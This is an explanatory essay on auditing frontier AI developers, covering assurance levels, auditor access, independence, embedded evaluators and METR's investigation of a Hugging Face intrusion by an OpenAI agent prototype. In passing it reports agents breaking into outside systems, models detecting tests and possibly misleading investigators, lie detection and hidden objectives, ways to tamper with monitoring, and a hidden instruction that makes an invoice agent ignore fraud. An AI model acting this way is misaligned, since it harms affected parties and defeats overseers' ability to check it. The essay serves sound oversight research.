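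At **AAL-3**, everything the company does is in scope unless there is a reason to exclude it. The internal prototype that broke into Hugging Face would have been in scope from the start, whereas an AAL-2 auditor might not have sampled it. The lead auditor works with the company for years, brings in specialists, and has full access to the models, the training data and internal messages about safety. Software monitors the systems continuously, and records of computing use help reveal undisclosed training runs.

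These auditors could detect most concealment and corner-cutting. They might conclude, for example, that they can see all major training runs and that the computing records show no undisclosed run above an agreed size. Tampering with the monitoring software or the hardware, or collusion between several parties, could still deceive them. Brundage and colleagues think a very sceptical reader would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high.

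**AAL-4** is for readers who assume that the company will cheat if it can. It draws partly on arms control and could be used to check an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China. Several independently chosen teams would inspect sites at short notice, interview staff and take sample chips apart to look for tampering. Employees could earn rewards for reporting hidden computers.

This level is meant to detect even fairly small secret training runs. The remaining risks are a completely new method of evasion and an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography. In the example conclusion, the auditors confirm from hardware checks and cryptographic logs that the company has obeyed limits on training models for dangerous tasks, even allowing for attempts to evade the checks.

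The dates for the two highest levels assumed that significant investment would begin soon. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. One helpful tool would be a way to prove which model produced a given answer. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a page from the research organisation FAR.AI, Anthropic has committed to developing a prototype.

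### Has any audit reached AAL-2?

According to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, Brundage and colleagues urged the leading developers to obtain AAL-2 audits within a year, or by about January 2027. Two outside assessments published in August 2026 went beyond ordinary testing, but neither matches the group's description of AAL-2.

AVERI, the institute that Brundage co-founded, carried out the first double-blind test of a proprietary, frontier-class model, Google's fast, cheap Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains that the evaluators could not see the model's weights and Google could not see their prompts or the responses. Hiding the prompts should stop a developer from preparing for them. However, AVERI tested only one model and did not examine how Google decides what to release. MINT Research's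 *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI gave its findings to Google confidentially and that nobody published a safety score.

The second was METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and used about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct a message board shared by the AI agents. They had unusually deep access to the evidence on one incident, but AAL-2 requires months of work at a minimum and a broader examination of the company. MINT Research adds that the agreed scope did not cover how the models' behaviour arose during training.

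Neither case settles whether any audit has reached AAL-2. A company may have had one under a confidential contract.

### Are the levels measurable?

How much confidence an audit's result deserves is much harder to check than how long the audit took, whom the auditors interviewed or what they could see. The descriptions of the four levels contain no error rates, so nobody can say whether an AAL-2 audit misses half as many serious problems as an AAL-1 audit, or nearly as many. The most direct way to find out would be to plant known faults in models and count how many the auditors find.

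An audit may also meet the requirements of different levels in different respects. METR's investigators had access to internal records, as AAL-2 requires, but they spent less time on site than even AAL-1 would normally involve. Without a rule for such cases, an auditor who wanted to please a client could choose the label that sounded best.

Another problem is that the scale combines confidence with breadth. At higher levels, auditors examine more of the company and examine it more closely. An auditor who recalculated one published test score from complete records could be almost certain about the score after two days, yet the work would barely qualify for AAL-1. The IAASB allows an auditor to give separate conclusions on different aspects of a subject, each with its own level of assurance. AI auditors could do the same, so readers would know which findings were well supported.

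Unfavourable findings often take less work to establish than favourable ones. One conversation in which the chatbot gives a disconnected number proves that it can fail, even if the test took five minutes. The AALs mainly describe how far readers can trust an assurance that such failures are rare. Brundage and colleagues accept that an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor, but most of their examples are of favourable findings.

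### Could a low level pass for a full audit?

A company could easily advertise an AAL-1 assessment as a full audit. Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 an audit, though they admit it would not qualify as one under some standards in other fields. Fortune (2026) compared it to the outside testing that AI developers already had, so a developer might get the label without changing much.

The marketing of AI certificates already uses broad language. Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, has joined with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company to offer a certificate. They call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. "Comprehensive" describes only how much the reviewers cover, so a customer would still need to know how sure they are, and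 whether their conclusion gives limited or reasonable assurance.

Under ISAE 3000, auditors may not report with a symbol alone, and must make a written report readily available wherever the symbol appears. An AI company could similarly link a badge on its website to a report that states the assurance level, the system examined and the main things the auditors could not check, and an AAL-1 badge without such a report should count for very little.

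### Does paying more buy more truth?

More money can pay for extra months, specialists and deeper access, which should reduce detection risk. Whether this is worth the cost depends on how much harm a missed problem would cause. In the earlier example, better tests might reduce detection risk from 0.25 to 0.10, which would lower audit risk from 5% to 2%. If a missed fault would cause $100 million of harm, and the company fixes whatever the auditor finds, the improvement is worth $3 million on average, far more than the estimated difference in cost between typical AAL-1 and AAL-2 audits. If the fault would cause only $1 million of harm, the improvement is worth $30,000, and the cheaper audit is the sensible choice.

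A higher fee does not guarantee better evidence. Some of it may go on paperwork. MINT Research reports that in the Gemini test, encryption added less than 5% to the computing required, and the main expense was the time people spent on legal agreements and reviewing code. If the client pays the auditor, a large fee can also make the auditor reluctant to upset the client. An auditor who spends more on the same kinds of test can still miss what those tests cannot detect.

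## What access does an auditor need?

An auditor's conclusions depend heavily on what the company lets them see. One auditor of the crisis chatbot might have only a customer's account, while another can also study the model's internal activity, read the company's logs and question its staff. Even with the same budget and criterion, the first auditor could not detect some of the problems.

### What each kind of access can show

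*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) takes the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box from software testing. With black-box access, an auditor can send a chatbot messages and read its replies. This is enough to estimate how often the chatbot fails, if the auditor holds enough conversations. A chatbot that fails 3% of the time would still pass 100 tests in a row about one time in 20 (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so 100 passes would let the auditor rule out a failure rate of 3% or more with only about 95% confidence. To rule out a rate of 1% or more with the same confidence, the auditor would need about 300 conversations without a failure. Both figures assume that the tests resemble real conversations and that the chatbot behaves the same way in both.

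Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model gave to possible next words. If the chatbot offered a crisis line but a different reply was almost as likely, the auditor would learn that the chatbot had only just passed.

White-box access lets an auditor see everything inside the model, including its weights, its activations (the numbers it computes while processing a message) and its gradients, which show how a small change would alter the output. The auditor can also fine-tune the model, or train it further. Gradients help the auditor find inputs that cause failures much more efficiently than trial and error, and fine-tuning can reveal a harmful ability that the developer's safety training suppressed but did not remove.

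Activations can also help an auditor show that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might adapt its answers to please conservative or liberal users. Test conversations can only supply examples of the model's behavior. If a classifier cannot identify the type of user from the model's activations, the model is less likely to be adapting its answers, although a better classifier might still find a difference.

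Even with the full weights, an auditor cannot see how the company trained the model or handles complaints. Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box" access for access to documents, source code, training data, deployment details and internal test results. An auditor who learns that the people who supplied training examples were unrepresentative, for instance, knows which biases to look for. For the chatbot, an auditor could find in the logs that someone switched off the distress filter last month.

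Auditors can learn from interviews what nobody wrote down. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends combining direct access to systems, staff interviews and document review, so that auditors can check each against the others. For example, a written procedure might require staff to update the crisis lines weekly, while the employee responsible admits to doing it twice a year. Staff may also censor themselves when an auditor is in the room, which is a reason to compare what they say with the logs.

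### The case against black-box audits

In January 2024, outside auditors of the leading models had black-box access and limited documentation. Casper and colleagues argued in a paper that month that this is too little for a rigorous audit. A language model accepts so many inputs that auditors have to guess which ones to try, and they will miss failures that only unusual inputs trigger. They cannot test a filter separately from the model behind it. A developer who knows the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying flaw. When auditors find a failure, they learn little about its cause.

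While lobbying the European Union in 2021, Google said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues called this claim unsubstantiated.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, published later in 2024, argues that an audit needs at least black-box access. Such access provides concrete evidence about the particular system, lets auditors use the same methods on any type of model, and carries fewer risks for the company than deeper access. The paper also maintains that black-box results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice.

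That guarantee now looks doubtful because models can detect when they are being tested. Charnock and colleagues cite research on OpenAI's o3 in which the model's rate of mentioning that it was being evaluated rose from 2% to over 20% during one stage of training. A model might also recognise a test without mentioning it, and an auditor who sees only its replies would be unlikely to find out.

### Does more access always help?

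Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured what an auditor gains from deeper access, more queries and more computing power. They simulated the auditor with a probe, a small neural network trained to carry out one of three audit tasks.

| Audit task | Models audited | Queries | Parameters in the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
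| Detect answers that the developer has swapped | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 |
| Detect lies | 4 language models: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B | 100 to 3,000 per model | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

The probe first received only the model's answer, then the raw score or word probabilities behind it, and finally the model's hidden layers, the intermediate stages of its computation, starting with the one nearest the output. The size of the probe represented the auditor's computing power. Goyal and colleagues ran every combination 64 times with different random seeds.

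In the fairness task, the probe estimated the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. A larger probe reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was fairly large. Deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. Goyal and colleagues explain that the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs contain the information the auditor needs. The chatbot's rate of crisis referrals is also an average over outputs, so its auditor should probably ask for more conversations before asking for the weights.

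Access mattered much more when the developer was dishonest. In the second task, the developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input, chosen to look plausible. Goyal and colleagues scored the probe by the chance that it would rate a random swapped answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe given only the classifier's final prediction stayed at about 0.5, regardless of its size or the number of queries. On average, adding the raw score raised the result by 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output by a further 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing and the layer nearest the input by 0.05. With more access, extra queries also helped, up to about 100 per model. Even with all this access, the average was only about 0.69, so an auditor could still miss many of the swaps.

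In the third task, the language models judged whether statements were true or false, sometimes under instructions to deceive. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output improved lie detection by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Probes scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts but no hidden layers, 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 when transcripts were plentiful.

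The value of access also varied between models. Full access added 0.21 for Mistral but only 0.08 for Gemma, whose lies were easier to detect from the text alone. For Mistral, but not the other models, extra transcripts could make up for hidden layers the auditor couldn't access. A law that required the same depth of access for every model might therefore require more than an auditor needs for some models and not enough for others.

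The probes did much worse on kinds of lie that were not in their training data. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind, in which a model under pressure chooses a different answer from its usual one, the scores for Llama and Mistral were close to chance. Training on more transcripts often made these results slightly worse, perhaps because the probes had picked up features specific to the lies in those transcripts. An auditor who reports that a lie detector found nothing should say which kinds of lie it was trained to detect.

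These experiments test only part of the 2024 argument. They used probes to read activations, but did not fine-tune the models, use gradients to search for failures, or examine training data and documents. The classifiers were tiny, with five input features each, and the lies came from a benchmark. A better probe might also extract more from the same access. The results count against the assumption that deeper access always improves an audit, and show that its value depends on the question and on whether the auditor can trust the answers.

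Some questions do seem to need much deeper access. In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran an "auditing game" in which teams searched for a language model's hidden objective. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team that had the weights and the training data found it, while the team limited to sending queries did not. This supports Casper and colleagues, but the successful team had both the weights and the data, so the comparison cannot show which mattered more.

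### Working inside the company

None of these experiments examined how a developer uses its models before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures and controls, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where a model is running. Apollo has an interest in the matter because it tests AI models for developers and hopes to work as an embedded evaluator.

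In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in the developer's offices. Charnock and colleagues set out seven questions that the developer and the evaluators need to settle.

| Question | Main options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What will evaluators examine? | Monitoring of the AI agents used inside the company; limits on what those agents can do; whether models pursue the goals their developers intend | At least these three areas |
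| How will they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with the same access as employees who do similar work |
| How long will they stay? | A fixed period, a flexible period, continuously | Continuously |
| When will they come? | When the developer chooses, on a schedule, after certain events, unannounced | Continuous presence, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
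| What terms will apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agree on all four beforehand |
| What will the public learn? | Nothing, only that a review took place, a summary, a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Who will hear about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board, a government body | A senior employee responsible for safety, then the board if the problem is very serious or remains unresolved |

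The recommendation on access includes a useful rule for disputes. The developer would have to give evaluators any relevant information they asked for or tell them its specific reason for refusing. Continuous presence is the most demanding recommendation, but it has precedents. The American nuclear regulator, for example, stations at least two resident inspectors at each power plant. Few organisations can do this work on AI, though, and evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for years may become reluctant to criticise them. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the evaluators' off-site colleagues should periodically review the findings.

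In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic testing some of the systems that monitor and secure the AI agents the company uses internally. The employee found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. METR described one as "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so a remote tester would probably have missed it. Anthropic fixed another within 24 hours. METR's public account of this one-off pilot describes no formal procedure for escalating a problem if Anthropic had declined to fix it.

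METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the second engagement, the investigation of the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined how the agents had reasoned and worked together. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI had asked to add, and OpenAI set the range of dates. The investigation did not cover the effectiveness of the company's safeguards, the extent of the security breach or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation.

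Over six days, the investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could request data but could not retrieve it from OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and closed to its own researchers too. METR had asked for more access than this in a proposal on investigating such incidents. According to The Decoder, METR wanted investigators to be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour.

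METR says that extra visits to OpenAI led it to expand and revise the report significantly. OpenAI had originally planned for two days on site, and for the first two visits the investigators relied on about 285 transcripts that the company had selected. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back and, at the third visit, supplied a broader set of 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had.

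The investigators then had more material than they could read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), so AI agents did much of the analysis, using about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI provided for free. The agents made mistakes that the investigators did not notice at first. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled the investigators. Auditors who receive this much data need enough time and computing power to analyse it, and preferably a model from another developer.

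METR lists a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, published in October 2026, by one METR employee and one from Redwood Research. The same month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. But NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that the pilot's access appeared much more restricted than the "employee level" access that chief executive Sam Altman had promised. Commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but also judged that the programme did not meet Altman's commitment.

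Readers learn little from the word "embedded" about what an evaluator could see. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks evaluators to be transparent about the nature of their access, their methods and their findings. Casper and colleagues drew a similar conclusion in 2024. An audit report should at least list any access the auditors requested but did not get.

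### Trade secrets, privacy and security

Companies have good reasons to be careful about giving auditors access. Goyal and colleagues note that people have used ordinary query access to work out a model's characteristics, extract its training data and train other models to imitate it. Evaluators on site may also overhear research plans or see files unrelated to the audit. Attackers can also target evaluators. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believed they had not reached any sensitive information.

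Having evaluators work on the company's premises can reduce the risk of leaks. They can use the company's laptops, see only the systems relevant to the audit and hand over their notes for inspection before they leave. American patent litigation offers a model for source code. The other side's experts read the code on a secured computer without taking copies, and someone logs each inspection. Evaluators will still remember what they saw, so Charnock and colleagues suggest a waiting period before they may join a competitor. Developers' own employees often move directly to rivals, so an evaluator bound by such a rule might pose less risk than an employee.

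Casper and colleagues proposed an interface through which remote auditors could run white-box tests without copying the weights. Another option is to let auditors write their tests on a mock model and mock data, and then run those tests on the real system. Neither method is completely safe, because an auditor could reconstruct the weights from some combinations of internal measurements. The double-blind test of Google's Gemini model protected both parties' secrets, but its evaluators could not see the weights.

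Privacy is the main concern with the crisis chatbot's real conversations. Medical researchers face a similar problem with patients' records, and some work in secure computing environments where staff screen everything before it leaves. An auditor could read the conversations in such an environment and take away only the number of failures and a description of each type. A stranger would still be reading about users' crises, so the auditor should read no more conversations than the criterion requires.

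Redaction is harder to get right. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed letting developers remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or commercially sensitive material and other parties' confidential information, but not findings just because they are unfavourable. OpenAI's terms were much broader. The company could redact anything not already public except the scope and terms of the engagement, and it limited the report to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. METR stated at the front of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. Such a statement helps, but readers have to take the evaluator's word for it. Who controls publication also affects the auditor's independence.

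Safeguards cannot protect a company from embarrassment if auditors find something bad. Charnock and colleagues accept that developers will largely have to bear this risk. Confidentiality agreements may also fail to keep findings out of court. An American judge ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. If audits remain voluntary, these risks could deter careful companies from agreeing to them, while companies that refuse all access avoid the risks.

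Tying access to specific claims can limit disputes. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. A company could then reasonably refuse a request unrelated to any claim in scope. To check the crisis referrals, an auditor needs test conversations, a sample of real ones, the filter settings and their history, and time with the staff who maintain the crisis lines. The auditor has no obvious need for the model's training data unless the tests reveal a failure that nothing else can explain.

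## What makes an auditor independent?

An auditor is independent to the extent that an unfavourable finding does them no harm. Readers can check this with six questions, shown here for the crisis chatbot.

| Question | A reason for concern | What the audit report could disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the auditor? | The chatbot's maker interviews several firms and picks the one with the easiest tests. | Who made the choice, and which other firms they considered |
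| Who pays? | The maker pays, and may hire the firm again next year. | The fee, who paid it, and whether any of it depends on the findings |
| What else does the auditor sell? | The firm earns more from installing the chatbot in schools than from auditing it. | All other business between the two companies |
| Who sets the questions? | The maker excludes conversations in Spanish because it knows they go badly. | Questions that the auditor wanted to ask and the maker refused |
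| Who controls publication? | The maker can delete findings, or delay the report until after a launch. | Every deletion, with the reason for it |
| Who can dismiss the auditor? | The maker can end the contract as soon as early results look bad. | The terms for ending the contract, and why any earlier auditor left |

An auditor can be independent in one respect but not in another. For example, a non-profit that accepts no fee still depends on the company if it needs the company's invitation to conduct another audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend combining several safeguards. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and standard terms of engagement would stop companies from shopping for a lenient firm. People would also have to observe a waiting period before moving between auditors and developers in either direction.

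Dismissal is the easiest of the six to overlook. A company listed in the United States must announce within four business days that it has changed its financial auditor, and say whether the two had disagreed. AI developers could make the same disclosures about their evaluators even if no law requires it.

### The Gujarat trial

The best experiment on auditors' incentives took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where polluting factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report them to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator on a two-year trial and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

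They randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. One group kept the old system. For the other group, the researchers made three changes:

- they assigned auditors to factories at random;
- a central fund paid every auditor a fixed fee;
- a separate technical team revisited some factories and repeated the auditor's measurements, which the researchers called back-checks.

In the second year, auditors in the reformed group also earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

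Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot), but the researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories they audited also cut pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters cut it most.

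Some auditors worked in both groups at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new rules. This suggests that the old system gave ordinary auditors a reason to lie and did not merely attract dishonest ones. Because the changes were introduced together, the trial cannot show how much each one contributed.

In a similar system for the crisis chatbot, the maker would pay into a fund, an outside body would choose the auditor at random from a list, and a second team would rerun a random fifth of the test conversations. Two features of the Gujarat system would be harder to copy. Chimney dust has a legal limit and a standard way to measure it, so a back-check gives a clear answer. The regulator could also punish a factory that broke the limit, which was probably why truthful reports led to cleaner air. Random assignment also needs several auditors who can do the job equally well. There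 may be only a few for the most advanced models, though a central fund and back-checks could still work with that number.

### Enron and what inspectors found afterwards

Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited the energy trader Enron until Enron collapsed in December 2001. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, including consulting. A partner who challenged the accounts would have risked both fees. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which stopped audit firms from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, made the board's audit committee responsible for appointing the auditor, and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect audit firms.

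Auditors still fall short under these rules. In 2023, PCAOB inspectors found at least one serious deficiency in 46% of the audits they reviewed, meaning that the firm had signed its opinion without enough evidence. The rate fell to 39% in 2024. Among the four largest US firms, it fell from 26% to 20%.

A poorly supported audit opinion can still be correct, and the inspectors deliberately pick many of the riskier audits, so these figures do not mean that 39% of company accounts were wrong. The deficiencies concern evidence, not conflicts of interest, so better rules on who pays auditors would not have prevented all of them. The public knows about the deficiencies only because inspectors check the auditors' work, and no such inspector exists for auditors of AI systems.

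### Choosing and paying evaluators of leading models

In September 2026, Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators in its offices. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes red-teaming models and testing their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work.

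Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the evaluation. It would prefer the money to come from a shared pool or from government, but neither source exists yet, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Accenture also has the largest deployment of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. Anthropic therefore selects its evaluator, pays it and sells it software. Accenture helps other businesses deploy AI, and a finding that Claude is unsafe could embarrass it in front of those clients.

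Accenture has annual revenue of around $70 billion, so it could survive the loss of one client more easily than a small specialist could. However, Enron's fees came to less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, and they mattered most to the office and the partners who earned them. The same could be true inside Faculty, so it would help to know whether its managers' pay depends on keeping the contract.

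### Who controls what evaluators publish?

Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in September 2026 that outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence". On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

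Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that the companies feared evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion included having employees observe the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Another source, familiar with past dealings with the companies, said that what the companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

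*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to the two sources, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control until at least 5 October. One of the sources said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October. Anthropic replied that this account did not fit all its work with evaluators. It said that evaluators it had worked with before decide their own methods, findings and publications, but that it keeps the right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it did not seek approval over whole reports, that it usually removes confidential details, and that evaluators can tell readers when it has made large cuts.

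The claim about the negotiations comes from anonymous sources, but Anthropic confirmed part of it in its reply. A right to approve reports is hard to reconcile with publication "without editorial control", even if it covers only an evaluator's first few reports. New evaluators also have the least bargaining power, and readers have no earlier work to judge them by.

A company's power to approve an evaluator's report is more dangerous than the power to redact it, because the company can stop the whole report by withholding approval. A redaction at least leaves a gap that the evaluator can point out. Evaluators who know that a company can block their report may soften the draft before anyone asks them to.

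Comments on a draft can also change a report in ways readers can't see. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) notes that METR and Redwood Research altered the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report on the Hugging Face incident after OpenAI commented on it. The investigators acknowledged this, and they may have agreed with every comment. Brundage and colleagues would give companies a structured chance to correct factual errors, without letting them influence the conclusions. Changes to emphasis and tone fall somewhere between correcting errors and influencing conclusions. If evaluators published the company's comments next to the final report, readers could judge whether a change was a correction.

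Evaluators sometimes publish findings that are unfavorable to a developer. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion". METR based this view partly on confidential material from Anthropic. It is encouraging that a company can supply evidence and still be criticized publicly, but this is only one case, and nobody outside can count the criticisms that evaluators decided not to publish.

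### The experts' letter

On 18 September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of groups that test AI systems, published the open letter on embedded evaluators. Its signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) lists its main conditions:

- evaluators can go directly to the board and the company's other governing bodies;
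- they are free to publish their results;
- the company cannot retaliate against them;
- they have the same access to systems, data, tools and offices as the company's own assessors;
- each company admits several evaluators with different perspectives and specialities.

Evaluators' access to the board matters because a manager whose project looks unsafe may also be able to end their contract. Having several evaluators makes it harder for a company to rely on one lenient firm, and if the company dismisses one, the others can ask why. But companies fear leaks, and having more evaluators increases the number of people who might leak secrets.

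The ban on retaliation would be the hardest to enforce, because a company can decline to renew an auditor's contract and blame the budget. *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) quotes David Duvenaud, a signatory who formerly led an alignment evaluations team at Anthropic, as saying that evaluators "have to be protected from retaliation". A fixed term of several years, paid in advance, would protect auditors more than a promise not to retaliate.

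The organisations behind the letter, including Forum members METR and AVERI, would like to do this work, so they benefit from conditions that favour evaluators. That is a reason to examine each condition on its merits, but it does not make the conditions wrong. The companies' proposal to stop evaluators from working at two developers at once deserves the same scrutiny. It would reduce leaks but also tie each evaluator to a single client.

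### When the auditor uses the auditee's model

People usually treat independence as a matter of relationships and money. Auditors now also use AI to read logs and test systems, and the AI may have the same weaknesses as the system they are auditing. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, argue that independence should therefore have grades. They score an audit from 0 to 3 on each of three scales:

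- **Control.** Self-review scores 0, a second team in the same organisation 1, an outside firm that the auditee pays 2, and an auditor whom a third party appoints and pays 3.
- **Shared technology.** An auditing tool that uses the same model, filters and hosting as the auditee scores 0. A tool with no learned component in common scores 3.
- **Evidence.** The system's own account of what it did scores 0. Records that even the company running the system could not have forged without detection score 3.

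The overall grade is the lowest of the three scores. An auditor appointed by a regulator would score 3 for control, but if that auditor ran the auditee's model on the auditee's own account of events, the audit would score 0 overall. If a company will not disclose which model it uses, the score for shared technology cannot exceed 1.

The argument for the second scale is mathematical. Suppose the audited system and the auditing tool each miss a fault with probability *p*, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. The probability that both miss it is

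**p² + ρp(1 − p)**

If each reviewer has a 10% chance of missing a fault (*p* = 10%) and their misses are unrelated (ρ = 0), both miss it 1% of the time. If their misses always coincide (ρ = 1), both miss it 10% of the time, so the audit catches nothing that the first review missed.

Using more copies of the same tool helps less than one might expect. If every pair of *n* tools has correlation ρ, together they are worth *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent opinions. With a correlation of 0.5, a thousand tools are worth just under two. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth roughly two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. So buying tools from different vendors reduces the problem without removing it. For the most important checks, Ghanem and Al-Bander prefer ordinary software with fixed rules, or a person who repeats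 the check by hand.

They also apply their model to an AI agent that checks a company's invoices. In one scenario, a hidden instruction in a supplier's note makes the agent ignore an irregular invoice. The table gives the chance that an auditor both notices and reports the fault.

| Audit | Control, technology, evidence | Chance of reporting the fault |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reports on itself | 0, 0, 0 | 0% |
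| Internal team, same model family | 1, 0, 1 | 5.9% |
| Outside firm, same model family | 2, 0, 2 | 8.9% |
| Internal team, different technology | 1, 3, 3 | 51.6% |
| Outside firm, different technology | 2, 3, 3 | 77.3% |
| Auditor whom a regulator appoints, different technology | 3, 3, 3 | 85.9% |

An internal team with different technology does far better here than an outside firm that uses the auditee's model family. But these percentages are based on assumptions, not measurements. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that 90% of a same-family tool's misses share a cause with the auditee's. If the true share were 46%, the value they infer from the nine judges, the outside firm's chance would rise from about 9% to 46%. The order of the rows is therefore more believable than the size of the differences between them.

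The single grade also leaves out a lot. An internal team with a second agent gets the same overall 0 as an agent that reports on itself. The control scale covers selection and payment but not editing, so an outside firm that the auditee pays scores 2 even if the auditee can edit the firm's report. An audit can also score 3 on every scale while addressing the wrong question, which Ghanem and Al-Bander call "well-attested irrelevance".

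Even so, the second scale covers shared technology, which the six questions omit. The Hugging Face investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, so they would have scored 0 or 1 for shared technology, however independent they were otherwise. An audit report should name the models that the auditors used.

### Who checks the auditors?

Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. It would be a non-profit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. They also propose a tiered accreditation programme with endorsements for particular specialities. Until the new body exists, AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers could pay for published studies of audit quality.

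The PCAOB's history suggests that an inspector of AI auditors could have confidential information leaked to the firms it inspects, or could be abolished by legislators. In 2018, US prosecutors charged former PCAOB employees and senior staff at the accounting firm KPMG over leaks of confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect. KPMG had hired some of the people involved from the PCAOB, and later paid a $50 million penalty. In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its duties to the securities regulator, but the provision failed in the Senate.

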